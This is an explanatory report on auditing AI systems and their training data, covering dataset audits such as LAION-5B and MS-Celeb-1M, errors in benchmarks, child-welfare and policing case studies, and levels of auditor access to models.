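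To find rare items, auditors run classifiers, which are programs that sort items automatically, and then have people check what they flag. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, did this with the best-known part of ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. They used existing models to estimate how many people each image showed, their age and gender, and how likely the image was to be sexually explicit. The results pointed to five classes of swimwear, underwear and miniskirts. Checking by hand, they found 62 images that were pornographic, showed exposed genitals, or were taken by voyeurs on beaches or up people's skirts. That figure is a minimum, because people looked closely only at what the classifiers had flagged.

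Classifiers also make mistakes. On the same training images, one model detected 97,678 people and another detected 132,201. Prabhu and Birhane attribute the higher count to more false detections. They also warn that inferring gender from appearance is scientifically flawed, although their audit used models that do this.

Auditors need other evidence to trace where the data came from. Many dataset builders collect photographs with a Creative Commons licence, which settles copyright but not privacy or consent. Prabhu and Birhane found photographs of children in another dataset, Open Images, and confirmed with the uploader that nobody had consented to this use.

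Auditors can use ablation to measure how much bad items in a dataset affect a model, which counting them doesn't show. They remove or change part of the data and measure the result. Suppose a captioning model applies a demeaning word to 8% of photographs of women, and an auditor retrains it without 2,000 suspect images. If the rate falls to 1%, but stays near 8% when 2,000 random images are removed instead, the suspect images caused most of the problem. Training a large model several times is expensive, and outsiders can rarely afford it. Ablation costs much less for a test set, because the auditor only has to drop the faulty questions and recalculate the scores.

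### 80 Million Tiny Images

Researchers at MIT and New York University built 80 Million Tiny Images in the 2000s to train software to recognise objects. A program collected 79.3 million thumbnails from image search engines, using nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, as the categories. The nouns included racist and misogynistic slurs, which became labels for photographs of people.

Prabhu and Birhane counted the images under offensive labels, which anyone with the dataset could have done, and looked at samples. Nearly 2,000 images were labeled with one anti-Black slur, and other labels included "child molester" and "rape suspect".

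ImageNet also took its categories from WordNet, and its creators had already concluded that only 158 of its 2,832 categories of people should remain. Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of the rejected categories in a third dataset, from the Chinese company Tencent. An audit of WordNet could have warned the builders of all three datasets.

The auditors recommended removing the offensive categories from Tiny Images. After press coverage of the audit paper in mid-2020, the dataset's creators instead withdrew all of it, apologised, and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. In their statement, which appears in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020), they explained that the images were too numerous and, at 32 by 32 pixels, too small for people to check reliably. Removing only the offensive categories would have left any offensive images that had harmless labels.

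### Microsoft's celebrity faces

Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset for face recognition research, in 2016. It contained about 10 million photographs of nearly 100,000 people, which Microsoft had gathered from the web without their consent. In April 2019 the Financial Times investigated the dataset, drawing on work by Adam Harvey, a researcher in Berlin.

Harvey (2021), in *Microsoft Celeb*, examined who was in the dataset of that name and who had used it. Harvey matched the names to biographical data from Wikipedia and found 69,219 images of 798 journalists. Many other people in the dataset were writers, academics or activists whom few would call celebrities. To trace its users, Harvey searched for research papers that cited the dataset, verified that more than 100 of them had used it, and recorded where the researchers worked.

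Microsoft had restricted the data to non-commercial research, which gave the audit a clear standard. The papers showed that companies including IBM, Hitachi and the Chinese firms SenseTime and Megvii had used it, as had researchers at a Chinese military university. Microsoft had also distributed the names of another 900,000 people, without photographs, so that researchers could collect images of their faces. A team linked to SenseTime used that list to gather about 7 million images of another 285,000 people. However, Harvey's records relied on citations, so they would not include a company that trained a product on the faces without publishing a paper.

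Microsoft took its face recognition dataset offline within days of the Financial Times report on companies' use of it. The timing suggests that the publicity mattered, but Microsoft did not acknowledge this. The newspaper's follow-up article, *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, published in the Irish Times, quotes the company's explanation that "the research challenge is over". Duke University and Stanford University also took down datasets that Harvey had uncovered.

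### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with captions. The German non-profit LAION compiled it from a public archive of web pages, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse, checked it for child sexual abuse material.

Most American researchers cannot legally view child sexual abuse material, so Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, had to search for it without looking at the images. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), the audit began with entries that LAION's classifier had marked as unsafe. A program called PhotoDNA converted each image into a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and compared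 it with the hashes of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can lawfully view the material, verified the matches.

Hashes identify only images that child-protection organisations have already recorded. To find others, Thiel searched for entries that closely resembled confirmed ones. In one part of the dataset, 27 PhotoDNA matches led to 2,773 further results, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*.

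The audit found 3,226 suspected items, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. Thiel considered this a significant undercount because the lists of known images were incomplete, many links no longer worked, and LAION's classifier missed some unsafe content. He thought the material probably influenced image generators, but that its presence alone did not show a drastic influence.

LAION withdrew LAION-5B on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. According to LAION (2024), its staff compared the dataset with more than 16 million hashes from child-protection organisations and with Thiel's list. They removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of them, and 5.5 billion image-caption pairs remained.

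LAION presents 2,236 as an upper limit, since many of the links were probably dead, and argues that it refutes claims of many thousands. But the figure covers only material that LAION's partners knew about in July 2024. It leaves out any abuse images that nobody had recorded, which was one of Thiel's reasons for suspecting an undercount.

404 Media had pointed out that if a cleaned version were published, anyone with the old list could compare the two and find the illegal links among the deletions. LAION therefore also removed about 65 million other entries, and 176 million in a stricter version, so that the illegal links are a tiny fraction of the difference.

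LAION also objected that it had learned of the findings from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Earlier notice might have let LAION act sooner. But 404 Media reports that a user had flagged a suspicious entry in August 2022, and that an engineer on the project took seven months to reply.

### What withdrawal achieves

When a publisher withdraws a dataset, new users can no longer get it from the official source, and researchers who continue to use it have to justify their choice. But withdrawal does not remove existing copies. In June 2019 someone posted Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M on a file-sharing network, where people had downloaded it 44 times by 10 June. Organisers of a face-recognition competition that year offered a 25-gigabyte download of faces from it. In November Microsoft researchers published a paper that used the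 data, and released a smaller version of the dataset.

Use of a withdrawn dataset may eventually decline. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) cites an earlier count of 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that still used MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal, and reports only four in December 2022. The two counts may have used different search methods, and neither would cover companies' private projects.

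Faults in a dataset can also carry over to datasets and models derived from it. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cite three face and person recognition datasets, including MS-Celeb-1M. They identified derivative datasets and models as a source of continuing ethical problems, and called for measures throughout a dataset's life. Derivatives don't always have the original's faults, though. The popular benchmark CIFAR-10 consists of pictures from Tiny Images, but its creators labelled them independently.

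Withdrawing a dataset does not change models already trained on it. Thiel's report therefore recommended that companies stop distributing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. By September 2024 the company Runway had removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). People who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

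Permanently withdrawing the dataset also leaves later auditors without access to it. A cleaned release keeps it open to inspection. People who built their own datasets from LAION-5B can also use Re-LAION-5B to find and delete the entries that LAION removed, but those entries remain in their datasets unless they do so.

### "Bias" and "accountability" in the abstracts

All three audits led to withdrawals, but few data audits state this as an aim. Of the 46 data-audit abstracts in the survey by Birhane and colleagues, 18 (39.1%) mention "bias" and about four (9%) mention "accountability". "Accountability" appears in 14% of product-audit abstracts and 33.3% of ecosystem-audit abstracts.

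The researchers read this as a sign that data auditors more often try to change research norms than to hold a dataset's creators responsible. The counts offer limited support for that view, because two or three more abstracts with the word would have closed the gap between data and product audits. The selection method also affected the counts, since the researchers found some of the papers by searching for titles containing "bias" or "accountability".

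An abstract's vocabulary is a poor guide to an audit's purpose or effect. Neither word appears in the abstract of Prabhu and Birhane's paper or that of Thiel's report, yet each audit led to the withdrawal of a major dataset. Word counts can show which topics authors emphasise, but determining whether an audit held someone responsible requires finding out what happened afterwards.

### Criminal-justice data as a test of fairness

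ProPublica published the records behind its 2016 investigation of Northpointe's risk scores, known as COMPAS. The records cover defendants in Broward County, Florida, who received scores in 2013 and 2014. Computer scientists soon began to use them as a benchmark for new methods of making algorithms fairer.

Bao, Zhou and colleagues argue in *It's COMPASlicated* that the COMPAS dataset and similar pretrial risk assessment datasets are poorly suited to benchmarking algorithmic fairness. These datasets record whether police arrested someone again, not whether the person committed another crime. They often record race as an official perceived it. A defendant's criminal history may also reflect discrimination in earlier arrests and convictions.

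Using arrests to measure reoffending can reverse an audit's conclusion. Suppose 40 of 100 people in each of two groups commit another crime, and an algorithm flags exactly those 40. Police rearrest 30 of the 40 in group A but only 20 in group B. In the arrest data, the algorithm appears to have wrongly flagged 10 of the 70 people in group A who were not rearrested (14%), and 20 of the 80 in group B (25%). Changing the algorithm to remove this disparity would make its predictions less accurate.

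The COMPAS records contain a processing error too. ProPublica wanted to know who reoffended within two years, so it left out people with no new offence whose records covered less than two years. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had not applied the same cut-off to people who reoffended. The data therefore contain too many reoffenders, which inflates the overall reoffending rate. The error should not affect ProPublica's figures for wrongly flagged defendants, because those figures cover only people who did not reoffend.

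Researchers kept using the COMPAS benchmark after both audits. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) lists and accepts the objections of Bao and colleagues, but uses COMPAS anyway so that readers can compare its results with those of an earlier method. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) also uses COMPAS as a case study. Researchers who abandon an established benchmark can no longer compare their results with earlier ones, so each has a reason to keep using one they know is flawed.

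### Wrong answers in AI benchmarks

Errors in the answer key are a more basic problem. *Jais 3* (2026) notes that Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten standard test sets were wrong. These errors matter little when models often fail, but once a model answers 97% of questions correctly, most of its apparent mistakes may be due to wrong labels.

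*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found a much larger effect in its audit of physics benchmarks. Experts examined 152 cases from three benchmarks built from public sources, and attributed 148 to the benchmark or its grading software and four to the model. Most of the errors on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics came from rule-based grading software. On the third benchmark, UGPhysics, the benchmark itself was at fault in 18 of 22 cases.

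After the auditors excluded flawed questions and corrected the grading, average scores on these benchmarks rose by 46 percentage points, to between 84.8% and 94.6%. They also re-examined the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test that experts wrote for AI models. On those questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% and Claude Fable 5's from 47.0% to 75.7%. The original scores had made both models look much weaker at physics than they were, though some of the increase may reflect an easier test, if the excluded questions were harder than the rest.

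Random checks do not always reveal the scale of such problems. The research group Epoch AI commissioned a second review of a random sample from FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and found errors in about 1 in 20. It later reviewed the benchmark again with the help of AI. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the new version addresses errors in 42% of the problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed. Because the earlier sample was random, the most likely explanation for the difference is that the reviewers who checked it missed many errors. Epoch AI was checking its own benchmark, so this was quality control rather than an independent audit.

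Benchmarks built from hard examples are especially likely to contain errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines vision benchmarks whose builders selected images that models had failed to classify. Suppose a pool of 10,000 images contains 300 with wrong labels. A good model is marked wrong on all 300, and it misclassifies 5% of the other 9,700, or 485. If the builders keep only these 785 images, 300 of them (38%) have wrong labels, up from 3% in the pool.

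Auditors can bias a benchmark by examining only the questions that models fail. The developers of Jais 3, an Arabic-language model, checked Arabic benchmarks by collecting every question that at least one strong model had answered incorrectly according to the answer key and asking three other models to review it. This is an efficient way to find correct answers that the key marks as wrong, but it cannot find questions on which every model gave the same wrong answer as the key, so the corrections will tend to raise scores.

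Correcting a benchmark's errors only sometimes changes how models rank. FrontierMath's rankings stayed broadly similar after its revision, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, but *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found that removing faulty tasks could shift public leaderboards significantly. Benchmark errors are therefore more of a concern when choosing between two models with similar scores than when comparing a strong model with a weak one.

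### When the training data is secret

All of these audits relied on data the auditor could obtain. When a developer keeps its training data secret, outsiders can look for traces of it in the model's outputs. The clearest trace is an image or long passage that the model reproduces almost exactly. Even then, the developer may have obtained the material from a copy or quotation elsewhere. A model may also have trained on a work without reproducing any of it.

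Auditors can look for weaker traces with a statistical test called membership inference. Language models tend to assign a higher probability to text from their training data than to similar text outside it. The auditor measures this probability for the texts in question and for comparison texts that the developer could not have used, then flags any text that scores above a threshold. The two sets must be alike in style, subject and date. If the comparison texts are all newer, for example, the model may assign them a lower probability simply because they mention recent events.

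Even a fairly good test makes many errors about individual works. Suppose it flags 60% of the books that a developer used and 5% of those it didn't, and the developer used 100 of a publisher's 1,000 books. The test flags 60 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900, so 43% of the flagged books weren't used. The publisher can still reasonably conclude that the developer used some of its books, because the test flagged 10.5% of them and would have flagged about 5% if the developer had used none. But it can't reliably tell which ones were used.

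Disclosure laws can provide information that such tests cannot. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Companies have until August 2027 to do this for models released earlier. In the European Commission's template, companies name the large public datasets they used and list the domains that supplied the most content scraped from the web.

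An auditor could learn from a summary that follows the template that a model's developer used LAION-5B, and so know to consider the faults that Thiel found. The summary does not include the data, and the template does not require a list of individual works. A photographer could learn that a company had scraped a particular photo-sharing site, but not whether it had used the photographer's own pictures.

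## Auditing the people and institutions around a system

Two counties could use the same child-welfare risk model and treat families differently. Suppose the model wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 families in each county. In one county, caseworkers can override the score, and they dismiss 60 of the wrong flags after reading the files. In the other, caseworkers must justify every override to a supervisor, and they dismiss only 10. The first county investigates 40 families without cause and the second investigates 90, but a test of the model's outputs would give the same result for both.

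To find the causes of such differences, an ecosystem auditor asks who bought the system and on what terms, how staff use or override it, who can appeal, and who is harmed by its errors. Some auditors also study the labour and resources that AI depends on. Birhane and colleagues count research on environmental harm and on working conditions along the AI supply chain as ecosystem auditing.

A test of outputs can make a harm look like an improvement. *A Sociotechnical Audit* (Radiya-Dixit, 2022) cites Google's targeting of homeless Black people to make its face software work better across demographic groups. A later product audit would find only a smaller gap in error rates between those groups.

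### How auditors study an organisation

Ecosystem auditors study public services more often than other auditors. Six of the 15 ecosystem audit abstracts in the survey by Birhane and colleagues mention interviews, workshops, ethnography or another qualitative method. Interviews and workshops can reveal how a system affects people, but the results depend on who takes part and what the auditor asks.

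Observation can reveal things that staff would not think to mention. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), an ethnographic study of child-welfare caseworkers, found that they poorly understood the algorithms they used. They recognised automated decisions only when the researchers asked about them explicitly, so an auditor who asked for a list of algorithms would have received an incomplete one. Both this study and *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), which observed one agency, cover only the caseworkers' side, not the families'.

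Records requests can produce contracts, manuals and sometimes code, but auditors depend on officials to comply. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent more than a year fighting for such material in some of its investigations of welfare algorithms. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) reports that officials in Rotterdam sent reporters key information by accident. Private suppliers can refuse more easily. According to an article from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the contractor NNIT cited confidentiality and would not explain its contractual arrangements when Amnesty International investigated Denmark's welfare algorithms.

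Auditors can also compare an organisation's practices with the law, or examine a model's design for policy decisions that nobody debated as policy. *The Devil is in the Details* takes the second approach to the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a child-welfare model in Pennsylvania. An auditor can compare several organisations by turning legal and ethical requirements into a checklist and scoring each one against it.

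### Two sets of workshops on child-welfare scores

US child-welfare agencies use predictive risk models mainly to help staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A model uses government records, such as earlier reports about a family, to estimate the probability of a proxy for harm, such as the child's later removal from home. A caseworker sees the score and decides whether to investigate.

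For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues ran workshops in 2018 with 83 people, including families in the child-welfare system, agency employees and service providers. Working with an agency that was developing a model, they asked participants about scenarios involving particular design choices.

In *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020), one scenario concerned support for young mothers. Participants approved of offering them services such as home visits. But they found it threatening to tell a mother that women like her had a 1 in 5 chance of having their child removed, and more threatening if the chance was 4 in 5. They wholly opposed mentioning a statistical tool in this context. Even an accurate estimate could frighten a mother away from help, and testing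 its accuracy would not reveal that.

*Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* reports that general distrust of the existing child-welfare system contributed significantly to participants' discomfort with algorithms, and it recommends more transparency and better communication. These remedies suit an agency that behaves better than families think it does. If families have good reason to distrust the agency, making them more comfortable with its algorithm does not address that reason.

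Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) worked independently of any agency on *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, which asks whether agencies should use risk models at all. They held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents with personal experience of the system. Most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California. Two workshops were for parents only, to reduce conflicts and power imbalances.

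Each workshop began with 10 minutes on how the models work. For the next hour, participants discussed what an ideal system for protecting children would achieve, the advantages and drawbacks of risk models, and how caseworkers should intervene in families. In the last 20 minutes, each participant wrote down at least four ideas for changing the models or the agencies, and the group then made a shared list. The researchers transcribed 10.5 hours of recordings, attached more than 1,000 descriptive codes to what people had said, and grouped the codes into themes.

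Of the 32 participants who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Twenty-six did not trust agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one did. Participants feared that the models would bring more surveillance of poor, Black and Latino families. Caseworkers also worried that if they disagreed with a high score and the child later died, they could be blamed because the tool had given a warning. That fear gives them a reason to follow scores they believe are wrong.

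One participant interpreted the agencies' data differently, saying that six earlier cases against a family could mean the agency had failed to help it six times. Others wanted researchers to use the data to evaluate agencies and foster homes, or to build a tool that would advise teachers and others legally required to report suspected abuse when not to make a report. Some suggestions involved no algorithm, such as giving money directly to families or abolishing the child-welfare system. A few participants thought the models could reduce individual caseworkers' bias until larger reforms arrived.

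The survey counts do not measure what affected families in general think. The researchers recruited 13 people through an organisation for affected parents that also trains parent advocates, so critics of the system may have been over-represented. Few participants had been in foster care as children, and people who had been might see the agencies differently. But the caseworkers' fear of blame would matter even if only some of them felt it. Another auditor could check it by finding out what happens to staff who override a score.

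The question an auditor asks also limits what the audit can find. Brown and colleagues were helping an agency with its model and found ways to make people more comfortable with it, while Stapleton and colleagues found alternatives to such models and reasons to oppose them. The two teams also recruited different people, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference in their findings came from the questions.

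### Police use of facial recognition in England and Wales

Radiya-Dixit designed an audit that outsiders could apply to any police force in England and Wales that identifies people by their faces. The questions came from government guidance on AI, court judgments and earlier research. Radiya-Dixit then revised them after talking to 35 people from police organisations, government, universities and civil society. The final scorecard has 41 yes/no questions in four groups:

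- *Legal standards* include clear limits on who can be on the watchlist, the set of faces that the software searches for. Police must also show that less intrusive methods would not work, and publish demographic data on the resulting arrests.
- *Technical reliability* requires police to test the software on different demographic groups, in conditions like those of real use, and publish the results.
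- *Human decision-making* covers officers' training, the reliability of their checks on the software's matches, and redress for people whom the technology harms.
- *Expertise and oversight* asks whether an independent ethics committee can veto the project and whether affected communities can influence it.

A "yes" scores 1 and a "no" scores 0, with no partial credit. An answer the public cannot find out also scores 0. In 2022 Radiya-Dixit applied the scorecard to three police trials. Two used live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passing crowds. In the third, officers used a mobile phone app to identify people.

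| Group of questions | Maximum | South Wales Police, live, 2017–19 | Metropolitan Police, live, 2016–19 | South Wales Police, phone app, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standards | 19 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Technical reliability | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Human decision-making | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Expertise and oversight | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 41 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The phone app performed well technically, since the matching face was the top result every time. It might have passed an audit of its outputs alone. But the watchlist contained all of the force's custody photographs, however minor the offence, including unlawfully retained pictures of people who had been arrested but not convicted.

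The live systems also performed poorly, although the false positive rate, which police forces often cite, can make them look accurate. In Radiya-Dixit's example, cameras scan 10,000 people and the software produces ten matches, seven of them wrong. The false positive rate, which is the number of wrong matches divided by the number of people scanned, is 0.07%. But precision, the share of matches that are correct, is 30%. In the actual trials, precision was 24% in South Wales and 19% in London. Officers reviewed the matches before acting on them. Of the matches they accepted and could later confirm or refute, 69% were correct in South Wales and 36% in London.

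The police can receive a score of 0 even when they took some action. The Metropolitan Police, for example, tested its software for bias but received no credit because it did not publish the results. The questions also carry equal weight, so failing to translate documents lowers the score as much as failing to limit the watchlist. The legal questions draw on a 2020 judgment in which the Court of Appeal ruled the live trials in South Wales unlawful, so the low legal score for those trials does not independently confirm the ruling. Radiya-Dixit also refined the questions after trying them on these three trials, so applying them to new deployments would be a better test.

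Radiya-Dixit supports a ban on police facial recognition in public places and does not accept a high audit score as a reason to use the technology. A police force could object that it can fail such an audit but never pass it. Radiya-Dixit answers that the questions set minimum standards and leave out some harms, such as stop-and-search operations that develop around the cameras. Radiya-Dixit and Neff (2023) present the scorecard as a model for researchers designing similar audits.

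The Metropolitan Police still uses live facial recognition. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), the force claims that its algorithm has settings at which demographic differences in performance are not statistically significant. The strength of that claim depends on how many faces the testers used. The same study adds that even unbiased software can burden marginalised communities if police deploy it mainly in those communities. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy, where Radiya-Dixit carried out the audit, likewise urged attention to the technology's effects on policing and communities when it responded to an accuracy test by the National Physical Laboratory.

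### An experiment on users of targeted advertising

*Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) combined an audit of an algorithm with an experiment on its users to test the assumption that people respond better to advertisements targeted at them.

The researchers paid volunteers in the United States to install a browser extension, and 244 completed the two-week study. In the first week, the extension recorded the advertisements each person received. In the second, it replaced each person's advertisements with those a randomly chosen partner had received in the first week. After each week, the participants rated a sample of advertisements on a seven-point scale.

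Average interest fell from 3.89 for people's own advertisements in the first week to 2.74 for their partner's in the second, so targeting seemed to work. But participants had also rated some of their partner's advertisements before the swap, and they rated them higher after a week of seeing such advertisements. A general tendency to give higher ratings the second time cannot explain this, because their interest in their own advertisements fell slightly. The researchers conclude that much of targeting's success may come from repetition.

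An audit of the algorithm alone would have missed this change in the users. The evidence is limited because the swap lasted only a week and 158 of the 402 people who completed sign-up did not finish the study. It also concerns stated interest more than behaviour, since participants clicked on only 0.057% of the advertisements they viewed. Auditors also cannot use this method everywhere. Lam and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to vary the risk scores that judges see when they sentence real defendants.

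### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam's city government tested a welfare algorithm for bias and also consulted the people it would affect. The city began designing the algorithm, Smart Check, in 2019 to decide which welfare applications its staff should investigate. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and investigations can delay payments that applicants urgently need.

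The city tried hard to make the system fair. The model used 15 characteristics, which did not include gender, nationality or age. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city disclosed everything immediately when the organization asked for code and documents.

Officials presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the council's comments led the city to use fewer variables and drop age. But in March 2022 the council called for the project to end. It argued that the project affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's data-protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy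 Deloitte had all approved the project, and the city continued.

Two months later, the city's analysts found that the model was biased against migrants and men. The figures that Lighthouse Reports obtained show how much the finding depended on the definition of fairness:

| Result for the first model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
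| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, so that each group would face needless investigations at the same rate.

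To do this, the analysts changed how much weight each past case carried in training. For example, among people whose applications had merited investigation, they gave less weight to those with non-Western nationalities. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and non-parents grew.

In mid-2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. It flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The bias had also changed direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could have reduced the flags, but has no equally simple explanation for the new bias. In November 2023 the responsible city official stopped the pilot,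 after the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The council had asked for this outcome 20 months earlier. Its argument about proportionality did not depend on which group the model favoured, so adjusting the training data could not have addressed it. But the city stopped only when it had evidence of bias, which only a technical test could provide.

The city had also checked its caseworkers' decisions and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. When it abandoned the model, it went back to relying on caseworkers, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. The Participation Council's Anke van der Vliet accepts that the existing process discriminates too. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts argues that preventing discrimination requires addressing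 its deeper causes, which applies to caseworkers as much as to algorithms.

Privacy law prevented Lighthouse Reports from seeing individual applicants' data, so it designed tests for the city to run and had to trust the totals it received. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, but the differences did not change the main findings.

### Replication, scope and influence

Ecosystem audits can reveal harms that can't be measured as an error rate, such as a mother's fear of asking for help or a caseworker's fear of overriding a score. They also easily lead to demands for policy change, because they examine who makes the decisions and under what rules. Radiya-Dixit called for a ban, and Stapleton and colleagues discussed laws that would require elected representatives to approve government surveillance technology.

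There are few such studies. The 33.3% of ecosystem abstracts that mention accountability appear to be five of 15. Even if those 15 were a random sample of all ecosystem audits, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 58%.

The findings are also harder to replicate than those of a product audit. Another team can submit the same résumés to a model, but interviews with different parents may raise different themes. Researchers can publish their questions and repeat the work elsewhere, as *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* recommends, since practices vary between states. If caseworkers in several agencies independently describe the same pressure to follow a score, the finding no longer depends on one group of participants. Yes/no questions make auditors' judgements more consistent, but Radiya-Dixit acknowledges that they can miss the complexity of a case.

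Birhane and colleagues say that the methods of ecosystem audits are often diffuse. Almost anything about an institution can seem relevant, and the institution can ignore a general criticism more easily than a specific one. Auditors can limit this problem by naming a specific deployment and stating their criteria in advance, though a narrower scope may exclude some of the harms they set out to find.

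Participation does not guarantee influence. Amsterdam's council changed the list of variables but could not stop the project. One participant in the workshops run by Stapleton and colleagues suspected that the researchers wanted to learn critics' objections so that developers could overcome them. Radiya-Dixit's scorecard therefore includes whether an ethics committee has a veto and whether the public can influence if and how police use the technology. None of the three trials met either standard. People can also gain influence without being invited to participate. Parents and teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, organised against an algorithm for predicting which children might enter the juvenile justice system, and blocked it.

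## What an auditor can see, and what that allows them to show

Lighthouse Reports had to rely on Amsterdam's own staff to run its tests because privacy law barred it from seeing welfare applicants' records. Most auditors face some limit like this, and it determines which claims they can support.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe several levels of access. An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs. An auditor with white-box access can also inspect the model's parameters and change them through further training. Grey-box access falls between the two, for example when an auditor can see the probability the model assigned to each possible answer. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around a model, such as source code, training data, design documents, records of its use and the developer's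 test results. An auditor may have outside-the-box access without being able to query the model.

### A credit-scoring model at each level of access

Suppose a bank uses a model to score loan applications and approves everyone who scores at least 640. A consumer group suspects that the model disadvantages recent immigrants.

With black-box access, the group's auditors submit 1,000 pairs of invented applications. The applications in each pair are identical except that one has a postcode from a district with many recent immigrants and the other has a postcode from a district with few. The system approves 570 applications from the first district and 610 from the second. The auditors can claim that the postcode alone changes some decisions. They can't say how many real immigrants have been refused a loan over their postcode, because real applicants differ from invented ones. They also can't tell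 whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, or whether the penalty comes from the model or from a separate rule that the bank applies to the model's scores.

With white-box access, the auditors could determine where the penalty comes from. If the model is a simple scorecard, which adds or subtracts fixed points for each fact about an applicant, they can read the points. They find that it subtracts 12 points for some postcodes and 45 for a domestic credit history of less than three years. An immigrant who loses points for both scores 633 instead of 690 and doesn't get the loan. The auditors can also state that no applicant loses more than 12 points because of a postcode. That claim covers every possible application, so no number of test applications could establish it. But they can't learn from the scorecard how many immigrants apply, or whether a short credit history really predicts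 missed payments. And if the model is a large neural network, they can't understand its behaviour just by reading its parameters, and even specialised analysis may explain only part of it.

The auditors need outside-the-box access to study the effect on real people. The bank's logs show that it approved 52% of recent immigrants and 60% of other applicants. Repayment records can show whether immigrants repay more reliably than other borrowers with the same score, which would suggest that the model underrates them. But these records cover only people who received loans, so they can't show whether the other applicants would have repaid. The training data may contain so few immigrants that little evidence supports the 45-point penalty. Design documents may reveal that developers tried a version without postcodes, found it almost as accurate, and kept the postcodes anyway. Loan officers can tell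 the auditors how often they overrule a score.

Yet this surrounding material can't establish how the current model behaves. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, explain that developers can train many models on the same data, and that these may differ in accuracy and fairness. The same is true of models that share a training procedure or a design. An auditor who examines the data and documents can find warning signs, but has to test the finished model to confirm them.

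Such warnings can still be valuable. Around 2017, Facebook's algorithm for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", which amplified emotional content. The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur report that Facebook did not detect the problems until 2019, and suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify or abandon the weighting.

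### The case against relying on outputs alone

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too limited for a rigorous audit. Auditors can't test every input, so their results depend on their guesses about which ones matter, and they can miss rare failures. They also can't separate a model from the filters a company has placed around it, as with the bank's extra rule.

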